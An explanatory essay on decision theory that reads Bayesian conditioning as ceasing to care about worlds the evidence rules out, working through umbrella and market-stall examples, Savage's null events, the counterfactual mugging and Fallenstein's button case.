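# Bayesian updating as ceasing to care about the worlds that evidence rules out

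## How can a probability express how much an agent cares?

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising opinions in light of evidence. An agent starts with a numerical weight on each way the world might be. When it observes something, it discards the possibilities that contradict the observation and scales up the weights on the rest. Statisticians, economists and philosophers mostly read these weights as degrees of belief, so that updating is learning, but a few writers read them as degrees of concern. If they are right, an agent that updates on a coin landing heads also stops caring what happens in the worlds where it landed tails.

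The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything, and explaining it requires a few of that field's terms.

A *possible world* is a complete way things could be. It specifies whether it rains this afternoon and what the neighbours have for lunch. Nobody can list whole worlds, so people group them by the details that matter to their choice. Four groups are enough for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

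| Worlds | Weight | Utility with umbrella | Utility without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy morning, then rain | 0.24 | 8 | 0 |
| Cloudy morning, then dry | 0.16 | 6 | 10 |
| Clear morning, then rain | 0.06 | 8 | 0 |
| Clear morning, then dry | 0.54 | 6 | 10 |

The *prior* is the column of weights, the ones the agent gives to possible worlds before taking any evidence into account; rain gets 0.30 in all. *Utility* is a number for how good things are by the agent's own lights, so a dry walk with nothing to carry rates 10 and a soaking rates 0. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum, over all worlds, of weight times utility:

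EU(a) = Σ p(w) × u(a, w)

Here p(w) is the weight of world w, and u(a, w) is the utility of doing a in w. For someone who has not yet looked out of the window, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.30 × 8 + 0.70 × 6 = 6.6 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.70 × 10 = 7, so they leave it at home.

*Conditioning*, the formal name for updating, sets the weight of every world incompatible with the evidence to zero and rescales the other weights to sum to one. When the agent sees a cloudy sky, the clear mornings become *excluded worlds*, and the weights of the cloudy mornings rise from 0.24 and 0.16 to 0.6 and 0.4. The umbrella is now the better choice, scoring 7.2 against 4.

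A *policy* is a rule that specifies what to do after each possible observation, such as "take the umbrella if it is cloudy, leave it if it is clear". An *updateful* agent conditions on what it has seen and then picks the best act. An *updateless* agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, even after it has made observations, though in the umbrella example both agents act the same way.

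### Four readings of the weights

The arithmetic works whatever the weights represent. The cryptographer Wei Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, a short post on the web forum LessWrong, discussed four interpretations he had considered or held and found problems with each.

- Only one possible world is real, and a weight is a belief about which one it is. This is the mainstream view. Dai objects that it seems arbitrary which world gets to be real, that most possible worlds contain no life, so that we would have to be very lucky to exist, and that nobody knows anything about the process that picks the real one.
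- Every possible world is real, and a weight is a belief about which of them I am in. Before any observation I have no reason to favour one world over another, yet the weights cannot all be equal. (If there is one world for every whole number, no equal weights add up to one.)
- Worlds differ in how real they are, and a weight measures the degree of reality, which some writers call "measure" or "reality fluid". Again it seems arbitrary which worlds get more, and again nobody has information about how the fluid came to be spread.
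- Every possible world is real, and a weight is the amount the agent cares about that world. Which worlds deserve more care looks arbitrary too.

All four complaints stem from the same problem. The prior is meant to describe total ignorance, but Dai sees no way to write one down without putting information into it. His example is the universal distribution, which weights each history of the world by how likely a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, is to output it when fed random input. Short programs turn up more often than long ones in random input, so simple worlds get more weight. This preference for simplicity isn't neutral, because there are many such machines and choosing one already puts information into the prior.

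David Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) shows how much the choice of machine can matter. On some contrived machine, "the laws of physics, plus Bigfoot standing next door" is a very short program. Defenders of the approach point out that, given unlimited evidence, any two machines eventually lead to the same predictions. Matolcsi replies that he has to decide whether to open the door with only limited evidence.

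Dai thinks the problem of the starting prior remains even if nobody really starts from ignorance because evolution has built useful expectations into our genes. We can trust those expectations to the extent that evolution resembles Bayesian updating, and then evolution needed a starting prior of its own.

Dai leans towards the care reading for two reasons. First, it tolerates arbitrariness best, because people are, in his word, "allowed" arbitrary values, whereas an arbitrary belief is a defect. Second, it fits updateless decision theory, on which the right agent keeps consulting its original weights whatever it has seen. Those weights can hardly be the agent's current opinion about where it is, but they make sense as a record of what it cares about. Dai regards updating and then maximising expected utility as an approximation to this theory that works in most situations.

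The first reason is weaker than it looks. Dai himself adds that treating probabilities as degrees of care turns one more hard problem into a problem about values, where it may never be solved. In the discussion under the post, he also denied that preferences are completely arbitrary, since moral philosophers do argue about what to want, though less conclusively than people argue about what to believe. Anyone who thinks values should be based on reasons still has to find reasons for these weights, but as values rather than as beliefs.

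### Moving a factor from utility to weight

Dai defends treating a probability as an amount of concern, which can sound like a category mistake, on the grounds that decision theory only uses probabilities by multiplying them with utilities. Choices depend on the products, so a factor can move from the probability to the utility, or back, without changing any decision.

In the umbrella example, the agent gives rain a weight of 0.3 and dry weather 0.7 before it looks out of the window. We can change the weights to 0.5 and 0.5 without changing its behaviour if we also multiply every utility in the rainy worlds by 0.6 and every utility in the dry worlds by 1.4. Taking the umbrella still comes to 0.5 × 4.8 + 0.5 × 8.4 = 6.6, and leaving it still comes to 0.5 × 14 = 7. Under the original weights, the agent thinks dry weather is more likely than rain, while under the new ones it thinks they are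 equally likely but cares more than twice as much about what happens in a dry world.

In general, we can multiply each world's weight p(w) by any positive number k(w) and divide every utility u(a, w) in that world by k(w) without changing the product p(w) × u(a, w). Rescaling the new weights to sum to one multiplies every act's total by the same constant, so the ranking of acts doesn't change. Dai's caring reading is the limiting case, in which p represents only concern, not likelihood. Below, we call the prior under this reading the *caring measure*.

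Economists have long known about this freedom, and they usually remove it by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in whichever world it occurs, which rules out the compensating factors. This is a substantial assumption. Money is worth a different amount to a sick person than to a healthy one, for example, which matters a good deal in health insurance. The resulting probabilities also depend on which good is assumed to have constant value. Suppose a dollar buys 100 yen in one world and 200 yen in another, and a trader is indifferent between a dollar in the first and a dollar in the second. If dollars have constant value, the trader treats the worlds as equally likely. If yen have constant value, the trader treats the first world as twice as likely as the second.

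Matolcsi runs into the same difficulty when he tries to define probabilities by betting odds. Someone who would choose one dollar if there is no hyperinflation over ten dollars if there is reveals little about how likely they think hyperinflation is, since ten dollars would then buy almost nothing. So he replaces money with chocolate and tests the definition on the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking a drug makes her forget it. Each time she wakes, she chooses between a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and a piece of chocolate if a random number generator comes up below p. Her probability of heads should be the p at which she is indifferent between the two. If two forgotten chocolates are worth exactly twice as much to her as one, p is 1/3. If the second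 identical, forgotten chocolate adds nothing, p is about 0.38. Her evidence about the coin is the same in both cases, so p depends partly on how much she values a second chocolate.

The exchange of factors shows that an agent's choices permit the caring reading, but the case for that reading has to come from something other than the algebra. According to Edward Elliott's draft paper *Realism and representations in decision theory*, the central claim of expected utility theory is that an agent prefers one act to another just when that preference maximises expected utility relative to *some* probability and utility function. Several pairs of functions may fit the same preferences. But Elliott also holds that representations which determine the same preferences need not be psychologically equivalent. The umbrella-carrier is a fair illustration, since expecting dry weather and caring more about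 dry weather are different states of mind even if both lead the agent to leave the umbrella behind.

### Caring about a world and liking what happens in it

Dai's readers asked what a probability of 0.5 for heads could mean if probabilities express how much an agent cares. One answered that you care equally about the versions of yourself who see heads and those who see tails. Another found this bizarre, objecting that people who care about living until tomorrow don't give death a probability of zero, and that they would step in front of buses if they did.

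The objection confuses how much weight an agent gives a world with how much the agent likes what happens there. A caring measure represents only the weight, which applies to good and bad outcomes alike. If you gave no weight to the worlds where the bus hits you, you would have no reason to look both ways. The theory represents your desire to survive separately, through the utilities you assign to outcomes.

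A harder objection in the same discussion was about wishful thinking. If no fact settles the weights, why not put them all on worlds where everything works out? One reply was that people do not care like that. If someone gave you a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real and that you must decide how much you care about each, would you put your savings into lottery tickets or carry on much as before? If you would carry on, you already care more about worlds with simple regularities. The objector agreed that this was a good point but still wondered what he would actually experience, and recalled that wishing had not worked when he tried it. The reply explains why a person with ordinary concerns would not switch to a rosier prior, but it gives no reason to change to someone who really does care only about the rosy worlds. On Dai's view, perhaps nothing could.

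Matolcsi has since made this freedom the centre of a theory. In a sequence of three posts from 2026, he first argues that formal priors and betting odds fail to define probability in general. He keeps probabilities for everyday questions, such as whether it will rain, but gives them up for questions like whether we live in a simulation. In the last post, *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, he proposes a replacement called Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care (OSAC). He argues that no reality fluid determines which versions of him are more real, so when he decides whether to carry an umbrella, he helps some versions and inconveniences others, and how to weigh them is a value judgement.

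OSAC spreads care over a collection of distributions, each a way of weighting worlds and moments within them, and caps the utility available from each. If one distribution has 2% of the total weight, then filling its universe with joy gives the agent 2% of the total utility it could get. That share stays at 2% even if the universe turns out to have a hundred times as many stars. The cap prevents an unlikely hypothesis with infinite stakes from outweighing everything else.

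Matolcsi also disagrees with the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who proposed caring about worlds in proportion to their mathematical simplicity. Matolcsi finds this about as compelling as weighting worlds by how dramatic they are, and gives simplicity for its own sake only around 0.1% of his care. Still, he has seen a world that looks orderly and contains no dragons, and he concludes that about 99% of his influence on what he values runs through worlds governed by natural law. He says the numbers are more or less made up, and admits that the main drawback is that he could adjust the weights in a hard case to get the answer he wanted. Seventeen years after Dai's post, the caring reading has a worked-out version, but the choice of weights is about as open as Dai left it. Matolcsi expects to settle the weights, if at all, by the same long reflection that he hopes will settle his moral values.

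### The counterfactual mugging

A reader asked Matolcsi what it could mean to update on seeing no dragons if the weights are not probabilities. He answered with a policy of getting a sword if you have seen a lot of dragons and not bothering if you haven't. Updating then means following the branch that matches what you have seen, while the policy itself stays the same.

Swords and umbrellas are easy cases because what an agent does after one observation doesn't affect the worlds where it observes something else. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case where the agent's action does affect those other worlds. In Nesov's version, the sides of the coin are reversed and the prize is $10,000, but a smaller prize doesn't change the structure of the problem.

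A reliable predictor you know to be honest tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks you for $100. On tails, you receive $1,000 if and only if the predictor predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor is asking for the money.

Nesov rules out the obvious ways around the dilemma. You had never heard of the game before the toss, so you could not have signed a contract forcing you to pay, and you will not meet the predictor again. Handing over the $100 gains you nothing in the world you are in, although a policy of paying would have looked like a good bargain before the toss. You began by caring equally about the heads worlds and the tails worlds, and your decision depends on how much you still care about the tails worlds after seeing heads.

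## What does conditioning do to a measure of care?

Conditioning settles the counterfactual mugging by giving the tails worlds zero weight once you have seen heads. If the weights measure how much you care about each world, this routine calculation drastically changes what you care about. A small example shows which step makes that change.

A stallholder is deciding what to bring to tomorrow's market. Act A is to bring umbrellas, which sell in rain, and sunglasses, which sell in sun, though neither sells under plain cloud. Act B is to bring soup.

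| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Utility of A | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Utility of B | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Under her prior, A scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.0 and B scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.3, so she plans on A. Then a forecast she fully trusts rules out sun.

Conditioning first sets the weight of the sunny world to zero. That leaves A with 2.0 and B with 2.3, so her preference has already reversed. It then divides the remaining weights by their sum, 0.8, which raises rain from 0.5 to 0.625 and cloud from 0.3 to 0.375. The scores become 2.5 and 2.875, and B is still ahead by the same proportion.

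The same holds for any example. Let E be the set of worlds that fit the evidence and p(E) their total weight. Then

EU(a | E) = (1 / p(E)) × Σ p(w) × u(a, w), summing only over worlds in E.

The factor 1 / p(E) is the same for every act, so it can't change their order. Any change in their order comes from leaving worlds out of the sum. If p(E) is zero, the formula is undefined, because there is nothing left to rescale.

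Anyone who skips the rescaling has to be careful with fixed costs. Suppose soup needs a licence that costs 0.35 in every kind of weather. With rescaled weights, B falls to 2.525 and still beats A's 2.5. The unscaled weights sum to 0.8, so with them the licence lowers B's score by only 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28, and B wins by 2.02 to 2.0. Subtracting the full 0.35 from 2.3 would leave B with 1.95 and wrongly put A ahead.

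On the belief reading, she rescales the weights to sum to 1 because she is now certain of rain or cloud. She doesn't have to rescale them on the care reading, where it seems odd to care more about rain because the forecast rules out sun. Only the ratio of her concern for rain to her concern for cloud affects her choices, and the forecast leaves that ratio at five to three, so she could keep the weights at 0.5 and 0.3.

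The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 axioms are a classic foundation for subjective probability, explicitly built this discarding into his definition of preference given an event. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) explains that he compared two acts by changing them outside the event until they agreed there, then asking which the agent preferred. If both of the stallholder's acts pay 10 in the sun, A scores 4.0 and B scores 4.3. If both pay nothing in the sun, A scores 2.0 and B scores 2.3. B leads by 0.3 either way, and Savage's sure-thing principle requires the preference to be the same whatever common payoff we pick. So a preference given "no sun" ignores the sunny world by definition, and Savage derived the formula for conditional probability only after defining preference this way.

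### The same sum under two descriptions

Most people would say the stallholder wants what she always wanted. She liked A mainly because it might be sunny, and she has learned that it won't be. Economists sometimes make this constancy an assumption in their models. For example, *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) has an axiom called ordinal preference consistency, which requires tastes to stay the same after information arrives.

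On the care reading, she used to give the sunny world a fifth of her concern and now gives it none. A utility of ten in the sun would be as good for that world as before, but she no longer cares about that world. On either reading, she adds 0.5 times the utility in rain to 0.3 times the utility in cloud and picks the act with the larger total.

The axiom about tastes doesn't distinguish between the descriptions, because she still ranks an outcome worth ten above one worth four. The axiom constrains how she ranks outcomes, whereas on the care reading some of her values are in the weights. The reversal doesn't yet mean that she disagrees with her earlier self either. If she had planned a choice for each forecast at the start, she would have planned to choose B after this one.

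### Derived and fundamental preferences

If conditioning does change her values, it matters how deep the change goes. Philosophers who study preference change distinguish derived preferences from fundamental ones. A derived preference rests on another preference and a belief. For example, you might prefer the 8.15 train because you want to be at work by nine and think the 8.40 would make you late. If you learn that the 8.15 isn't running, that preference disappears, though your aims haven't changed. A fundamental preference rests on no further preference. If someone keeps asking why you prefer one thing to another, you eventually answer "I just do", and you have probably then reached a fundamental preference.

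News can change either kind of preference. Suppose a keen pianist hears that her old teacher has died, and over the following months she loses interest in music. The news caused the change but gave her no reason for it, because it wasn't evidence that music was worse than she had thought. Her fundamental preferences changed, even though information triggered the change.

On the belief description, the stallholder is like the commuter. She wants a good day's trade, and she learns from the forecast which load will bring it. On the care description, her new preference for B is still derived, but partly from weights that have themselves changed, and those weights may not derive from anything else. In the discussion under *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai treated the choice of initial weights as a question for moral philosophy, like the choice of a utility function. If he is right, a weight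 of 0.2 on the sunny world can be a fundamental preference, and its fall to zero is then a change in a fundamental preference.

The stallholder's change also looks more like the pianist's than the commuter's. Dai's version of the care reading treats all possible worlds as real. On that version, the stallholder learns from the forecast that she isn't in the sunny world. She doesn't learn that the sunny world is missing, or that sunglasses do less good there than she supposed. This leaves the question of why she should stop caring about what happens there, which doesn't arise on the belief description.

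The comparison with grief is limited, though, because changes of heart are usually gradual and partial, and they don't follow a formula. Conditioning instantly removes all her care for the worlds ruled out and leaves the ratios between her other concerns unchanged. It would also happen every time she noticed anything. In a person, such a regular pattern would suggest a standing rule more than a long series of changes of heart.

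On the care reading, an agent's probability weights partly reflect its values, so conditioning may change those values even when the utilities of outcomes stay fixed. This is easy to miss in Savage's framework, where an agent's preference between acts can change because either the utilities or the probabilities change. Theorists normally count only a change in utilities as fundamental, and by that test conditioning never changes values, because it changes only the weights.

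### Worlds, people and counterparts

"Ceasing to care about the sunny world" could mean several things, which can lead to different choices. Suppose A's utility of 10 in the sun is made up of 6 for the takings of the stallholder's *counterpart*, the version of her in that world, and 4 for the customers, who would otherwise squint all day. This can affect her decision only if what she does in the rain or cloud makes a difference in the sunny world, so suppose a predictor stocks the sunny stall with whatever it predicts she will load in the rain or cloud.

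Conditioning removes all ten units of her concern for the ruled-out world, so B wins by 2.3 to 2.0. If she stops caring only about her counterpart there, the customers still contribute 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and A wins by 2.8 to 2.3. If she stops caring about the customers but not her counterpart, A wins by 3.2 to 2.3. She prefers A whenever she keeps more than 1.5 of the original ten units.

Someone who doesn't care what happens to the versions of themselves who saw different evidence hasn't yet accepted conditioning. They have given up one kind of self-interest, but they may still care about strangers in the worlds their evidence rules out. Ceasing to care about any of the people there isn't enough either, because concerns about other things could remain. In the discussion under another of Dai's posts, *Where do selfish values come from?*, one reader pointed out that he could care about the number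 of ducks in a pond near where he grew up, although he can't see it.

In the post itself, Dai described an agent that stops caring about people instead of worlds. It starts out caring about everyone, and each time it makes an observation, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same one. As observations accumulate, fewer people share them all, until the agent cares only about itself and any exact duplicates. Dai was trying to explain how human beings could come to put themselves first, given that nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain.

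This agent treats excluded worlds much as conditioning does, since nobody in the sunny world has received an accurate forecast of no sun. But if the stallholder worked this way and had a sister asleep upstairs, she would stop caring about her sister on hearing the forecast, because her sister hasn't heard it. If she conditioned instead, she would still care about her sister, who lives in a world that fits the evidence. Losing concern for excluded worlds is therefore different from becoming selfish, and an altruist who conditions still cares about everyone in the worlds that remain.

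### One rule, applied to new evidence

There is a rival description on which nothing fundamental changes. The stallholder has always followed one rule, "care about the worlds that fit my evidence", and the forecast has only changed what the rule picks out. We can write the rule as a function of two things, a world w and a body of evidence e:

c(w, e) = p(w) if w fits e, and 0 if it doesn't.

This gives the sunny world 0.2 before the forecast and zero afterwards. The function c stays the same, and only e changes. Similarly, someone who supports the football team of whatever town she lives in will cheer for different players after moving from Leeds to Hull, though her rule for choosing a team hasn't changed.

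Values of this sort are *indexical*, meaning they refer to the agent's own position, such as who it is, where it is or what it has seen. Another of Dai's readers compared pointing at oneself to a file offset, a number that marks where some data begin in a computer's storage. The same number points to different data on a different computer.

A fixed rule can still produce conflict between earlier and later preferences. In one case from the same discussion, an egoist is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist hopes that the copy will choose the two units. Once the copy exists, it takes the one unit for itself. Both preferences follow from the rule "more pleasure for me", but "me" refers to someone different after the copying.

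Changes are suspiciously easy to describe this way. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that people's basic tastes are stable, and that apparent changes in taste come from changed circumstances. Someone who gives up shoulder pads, for example, may have wanted social distinction all along, and shoulder pads no longer provide it. Critics have replied that anyone can defend the claim of stable tastes by describing the options finely enough, but that this makes the agent more complicated and less believable. One could even say that the pianist had always followed the rule "love music until your teacher dies". Nobody would believe it, because she never held that rule and wouldn't offer it as a reason, whereas the football supporter does hold her rule and would give it to anyone who asked.

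The stallholder might defend her rule by saying that she only ever cared about the real world and didn't know which one it was. That is a good reason, and it means her old concern for the sunny world derived from her concern for the real one. But it also turns the 0.2 back into a degree of belief, so her rule is just ordinary decision theory restated. She might instead say that all these worlds are real and that she cares about each by the amount in the table, provided it fits her evidence. This keeps the caring measure, but she then has to defend the proviso, and she can no longer say that the excluded worlds don't exist.

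An agent who stops caring about the worlds her evidence rules out could perhaps defend this as a kind of partiality. Parents favour their own children without believing that other children are unreal, and hardly anyone asks them to justify it. She might favour the worlds she could be in for a similar reason. The parallel is imperfect, since conditioning gives the excluded worlds a weight of exactly zero, and few parents give other people's children no weight at all.

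In a comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a post defending agents that update on facts about their own existence and position, Dai suggested that such updating may be correct for people who have indexical values. He considered whether people ought to have indexical values a separate and open question.

### What choices cannot show

An agent's behavior doesn't always show whether its values have changed. Besides the agent that stops caring about people, Dai's post considers one whose utility depends only on its own perceptions. His example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that no computer could actually run. AIXI's utility function never changes, while the other agent's changes with every observation. By Dai's account, both refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging, so the refusal doesn't distinguish them.

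The difficulty goes back to Savage, who called an event *null* if the agent is indifferent between any two acts that differ only in that event. Pawitan and Lee take this to mean an event the agent doesn't care about enough for it to affect any preference, rather than an impossible one. They say that all life-threatening events are null for a man who doesn't care what happens to his money after he dies. But Savage's theorem gives every null event a probability of zero, as though the man thought he couldn't die.

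*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) discusses a case well known among decision theorists. Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. Smith, a surgeon, puts her chance of survival at one half, but if she dies, nothing will matter to him any more. When a decision theorist offers him bets, he always prefers those that pay out if she lives. Savage's method then implies that Smith considers her death impossible.

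Baccelli calls an event *cognitively* null if the agent gives it no probability, and *conatively* null if the agent doesn't care which outcome it gets there. The same choices fit both descriptions. We can give a null event almost any probability, as long as we make every outcome in it equally good. After the forecast, the stallholder's choices would fit a 90% belief in sun, with 6.25% for rain and 3.75% for cloud, if she didn't care what happened in the sun. B would still score higher, 0.2875 to 0.25, leaving out a constant added to both acts.

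Even a cleverer experiment might not separate the stallholder's probabilities from her utilities. According to Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, the prevailing view among theorists who rely only on observed choices is that the two can be separated only when the agent can influence which state of the world comes about. He argues that influence isn't necessary, but he sets null events aside because the solutions he examines make no significant progress on them. The sunny world is now a null event for the stallholder, and she can't influence whether she is in it.

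The more promising test in Baccelli's earlier paper goes beyond choices by having Smith rank hypothetical outcomes, such as "$50 and the operation has failed", and lotteries over such outcomes at stated odds. If he still doesn't mind what he gets when the operation fails, the failure is conatively null. If he does mind, the failure was null only because he thought it wouldn't happen. But many of these preferences can't correspond to real choices, since nobody can offer Smith a lottery that sets his wife's odds of survival. An investigator has to rely on what he says, or on what he would choose if his beliefs were different.

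We can ask the stallholder the same question: "Suppose it turns out sunny. Would you rather have brought sunglasses or soup?" If she shrugs, she has stopped caring what happens if it is sunny. If she says sunglasses, she may just believe that it won't be sunny. But she would also say sunglasses if she followed the constant rule, because in imagining a sunny day she also imagines having different evidence. To tell these possibilities apart, we have to ask whether she cares how her counterpart's day goes in the sunny world, given that she is not in that world herself. She might deny that the counterpart exists, which would be a claim about reality. Or she might accept that the counterpart exists but say that she has only ever cared about worlds she could be in herself.

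The constant rule and a lasting change of values would also lead to different behaviour if she forgot the forecast overnight. If she applied the constant rule to whatever evidence she still had, the sunny world's weight would return to 0.2 and she would load the umbrellas and sunglasses. If her values had changed, she would remain indifferent to the sunny world and pack the soup without knowing why. Even this isn't conclusive, because people often go on believing things long after they forget how they learned them, and a leftover belief that it won't be sunny would also lead her to pack the soup.

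## Is conditioning exactly the same as becoming indifferent?

The stallholder could leave out the rescaling because her plans had no effect on whether she heard the forecast, so the worlds that fit it had a total weight of 0.8 whichever load she packed. But if someone decides what to show you by predicting how you will react, your policy affects which worlds you make the observation in. The total weight of those worlds can then differ between policies, and dividing by it can change which policy ranks highest.

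In 2014 Benja Fallenstein, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used cases like this to check whether conditioning is the same as becoming indifferent to the worlds that evidence rules out.

### Three rules

As in the umbrella and market tables, a world w fixes everything except what the agent does and what follows from it. Following a policy π in w gives utility u(π, w). The function m(π, w) is 1 if following π in w results in a version of the agent with exactly this observation, and 0 otherwise. Fallenstein describes this as whether the agent exists in w as the observer who is now deciding. An agent who is alive in w but has seen something different still gets a 0.

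- The *prior rule* picks the policy with the highest Σ p(w) × u(π, w). An updateless agent follows this rule, which Fallenstein set out in an earlier post, *SUDT a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics*.
- The *conditional rule* picks the policy with the highest Σ p(w) × m(π, w) × u(π, w), divided by Σ p(w) × m(π, w). This is expected utility given that you exist as the observer. Fallenstein calls it naive Bayesian decision theory.
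- The *indifference rule* picks the policy with the highest Σ p(w) × m(π, w) × u(π, w), with no division. It is the prior rule with the utility of every world where you don't exist as the observer set to zero. Fallenstein's name for it is pseudo-Bayesian decision theory.

The score of a policy π under the conditional rule is its score under the indifference rule divided by D(π), the prior probability that you will exist as the observer if you follow π.

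If m doesn't depend on the policy, then D is the same positive number for every policy, like the stallholder's 0.8. Dividing by it can't change the policies' order, so the two rules always rank them the same way. This is also true in the counterfactual mugging, because the predictor asks you for $100 whenever the coin lands heads, whether or not you would pay, so D is 0.5 for both policies. Counting dollars as utility, paying scores −100 under the conditional rule and −50 under the indifference rule, and refusing scores zero under both.

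The conditional rule works like an average and the indifference rule like a total. A school that ranks teaching methods by its pupils' average mark will get the same ranking from their total marks if every method leaves it with the same number of pupils. If some methods cause pupils to leave, the two rankings can differ.

### The button

You wake up in the year 2100, and a predictor hands you a box with a button on it. Pressing costs you 1 unit of utility and does nothing else. The predictor explains that it would have woken you in any case, but that it hands over the button in only two situations. Either humanity survived and it predicted that you would press, or humanity died out and it predicted that you would refuse. Survival and extinction were equally likely, survival is worth 1,000, and the predictor errs 1% of the time. (Fallenstein's original penalty for pressing was far worse, but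 Fallenstein later agreed that losing a dollar would have made the same point.)

| World | Weight | If you would press | If you would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives, predictor right | 0.495 | Button, 999 | No button, 1,000 |
| Humanity survives, predictor wrong | 0.005 | No button, 1,000 | Button, 1,000 |
| Humanity dies out, predictor right | 0.495 | No button, 0 | Button, 0 |
| Humanity dies out, predictor wrong | 0.005 | Button, −1 | No button, 0 |

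The prior rule includes every cell. Pressing scores 0.495 × 999 + 0.005 × 1,000 − 0.005 × 1 = 499.5, and refusing scores 500. The gap of 0.5 is the 1 point lost by pressing times the 0.5 chance of having a button to press.

The indifference rule counts only the cells with a button. Pressing scores 0.495 × 999 − 0.005 × 1 = 494.5 and refusing scores 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, so an agent that follows this rule presses the button.

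Conditioning doesn't help. Here the policy affects which worlds contain the button, but their total weight is 0.5 either way. The conditional rule therefore doubles both scores, to 989 and 10, and the agent still presses.

To see why this is a mistake, imagine a thousand runs of the story with people who press and a thousand with people who refuse. Humanity survives in about 500 runs of each. The pressers hold a button in about 500 runs, and humanity has survived in 495 of those. The refusers also hold one in about 500 runs, but humanity is gone in 495 of those. Pressing changes which runs the button appears in, but saves nobody. An agent that follows the conditional rule compares a set of worlds where humanity mostly survived with a set where it mostly didn't, and attributes the difference to pressing. An agent that follows the indifference rule can admit that it has no influence over humanity's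 survival. It presses because it can influence which worlds contain a version of itself holding a button, and it doesn't care about worlds that don't contain one.

One of Fallenstein's readers still thought pressing the button sounded right, at least for anyone who takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put a million dollars in that box if it expects you to leave a visible thousand behind. Another reader replied that you should ask which policy you would commit to before the story starts. Committing to leave the thousand gets the million put in the box, whereas committing to press the button only determines when you will see the button and whether you will pay.

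### Is updating to blame?

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a blackmail case with the same either/or structure. An automated stock trader thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the trader perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends the trader a message asking for $100 million, but only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the trader will pay on reading the message. The message explains all this.

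An *evidential* reasoner judges each act by what is probably true given that it acts that way. If it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million, so it pays. A *causal* reasoner judges each act only by what the act causes. Paying can't undo a scandal, so it refuses. Before any message arrives, a trader that would pay can expect to lose 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million, and one that would refuse can expect to lose $0.6 million.

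Both reasoners have read the message and updated on it, so updating can't be the whole problem. The evidential reasoner goes wrong by using a different updated probability for each act it considers. Fallenstein's conditional rule does the same with the button. Suppose you instead use the same probability q for both options, where q is the probability that humanity survived given that you are holding the button. Pressing scores 1,000q − 1 and refusing scores 1,000q, so you refuse regardless of q.

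This can also be put in terms of care. We can sort the worlds by what the predictor predicted, instead of by whether it was right, as the table does. Then, whatever you do, the button appears in the worlds where humanity survived and the prediction was "press", and in those where humanity died out and the prediction was "refuse". If you also hold the weights of those worlds fixed while comparing your options, m no longer depends on your policy. Ceasing to care about the other worlds then matches conditioning exactly, and both lead you to refuse. A causal theorist could fairly say that Fallenstein has found a fault in evidential reasoning, not in conditioning. But this kind of updating still makes you refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging, so it doesn't help anyone who thinks you should pay there.

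Critics following the philosopher David Lewis accuse evidential decision theory of "managing the news", like an ostrich with its head in the sand. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, find the charge questionable. They argue that to know how much utility you would get from an act, you should look only at worlds where you perform it, and the probability of a state in those worlds is just its probability given the act. The statistic behind this defence is accurate in the button case, where 99% of button holders who press live in worlds where humanity survived, against 1% of those who refuse. But I doubt that it gives anyone a reason to press, because the 1,000 units are for humanity's survival, and humanity survives in just as many worlds if everyone refuses.

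Another reader asked whether the button differed in principle from the *smoking lesion*, an old puzzle where a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, while smoking itself is harmless. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that evidential reasoners can smoke if they know themselves well enough. Someone who has noticed the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds none. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) uses a version of the blackmail case, with termites in place of the scandal, in which this defence fails. Their evidential agent, Eve, pays even if she knows herself perfectly and knows that she is going to pay. The letter itself links her choice to the termites, so self-knowledge doesn't remove the link, and the same is true of the button.

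Abram Demski's essay *Coherent care* gives another reason to set the smoking puzzle aside. An agent that knows it follows a theory on which it smokes can't believe that the general statistics on smokers apply to it, so the puzzle misdescribes its situation. The button story doesn't have this problem, because the predictor's rule determines what happens to an agent with any policy.

Fallenstein also considered patching the conditional rule to exclude a world only if you wouldn't exist there as the observer under *any* policy. Each of the four worlds in the table contains the button under one policy or the other, so you would exclude none of them and would refuse. Fallenstein found this ad hoc, because the worlds you exclude would depend on which options you happen to list.

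### What is a world without you worth?

Both rules fail in the button case. To tell them apart, we need a case where D differs between policies, and we then also have to ask where zero is on the utility scale.

The zero of a utility scale is a convention, like the zero of a temperature scale, so adding a constant k to every utility leaves the preferences unchanged. Under both the prior rule and the conditional rule, this raises every policy's score by k. For the conditional rule, this is because the rescaled weights sum to one. Under the indifference rule, a policy's score changes by k × D(π), so a positive k favours policies that make you more likely to exist, and a negative k disfavours them. The school has the same problem with totals. If it adds ten marks to every paper, the averages all rise by ten, but the totals rise most for the methods that keep the most pupils.

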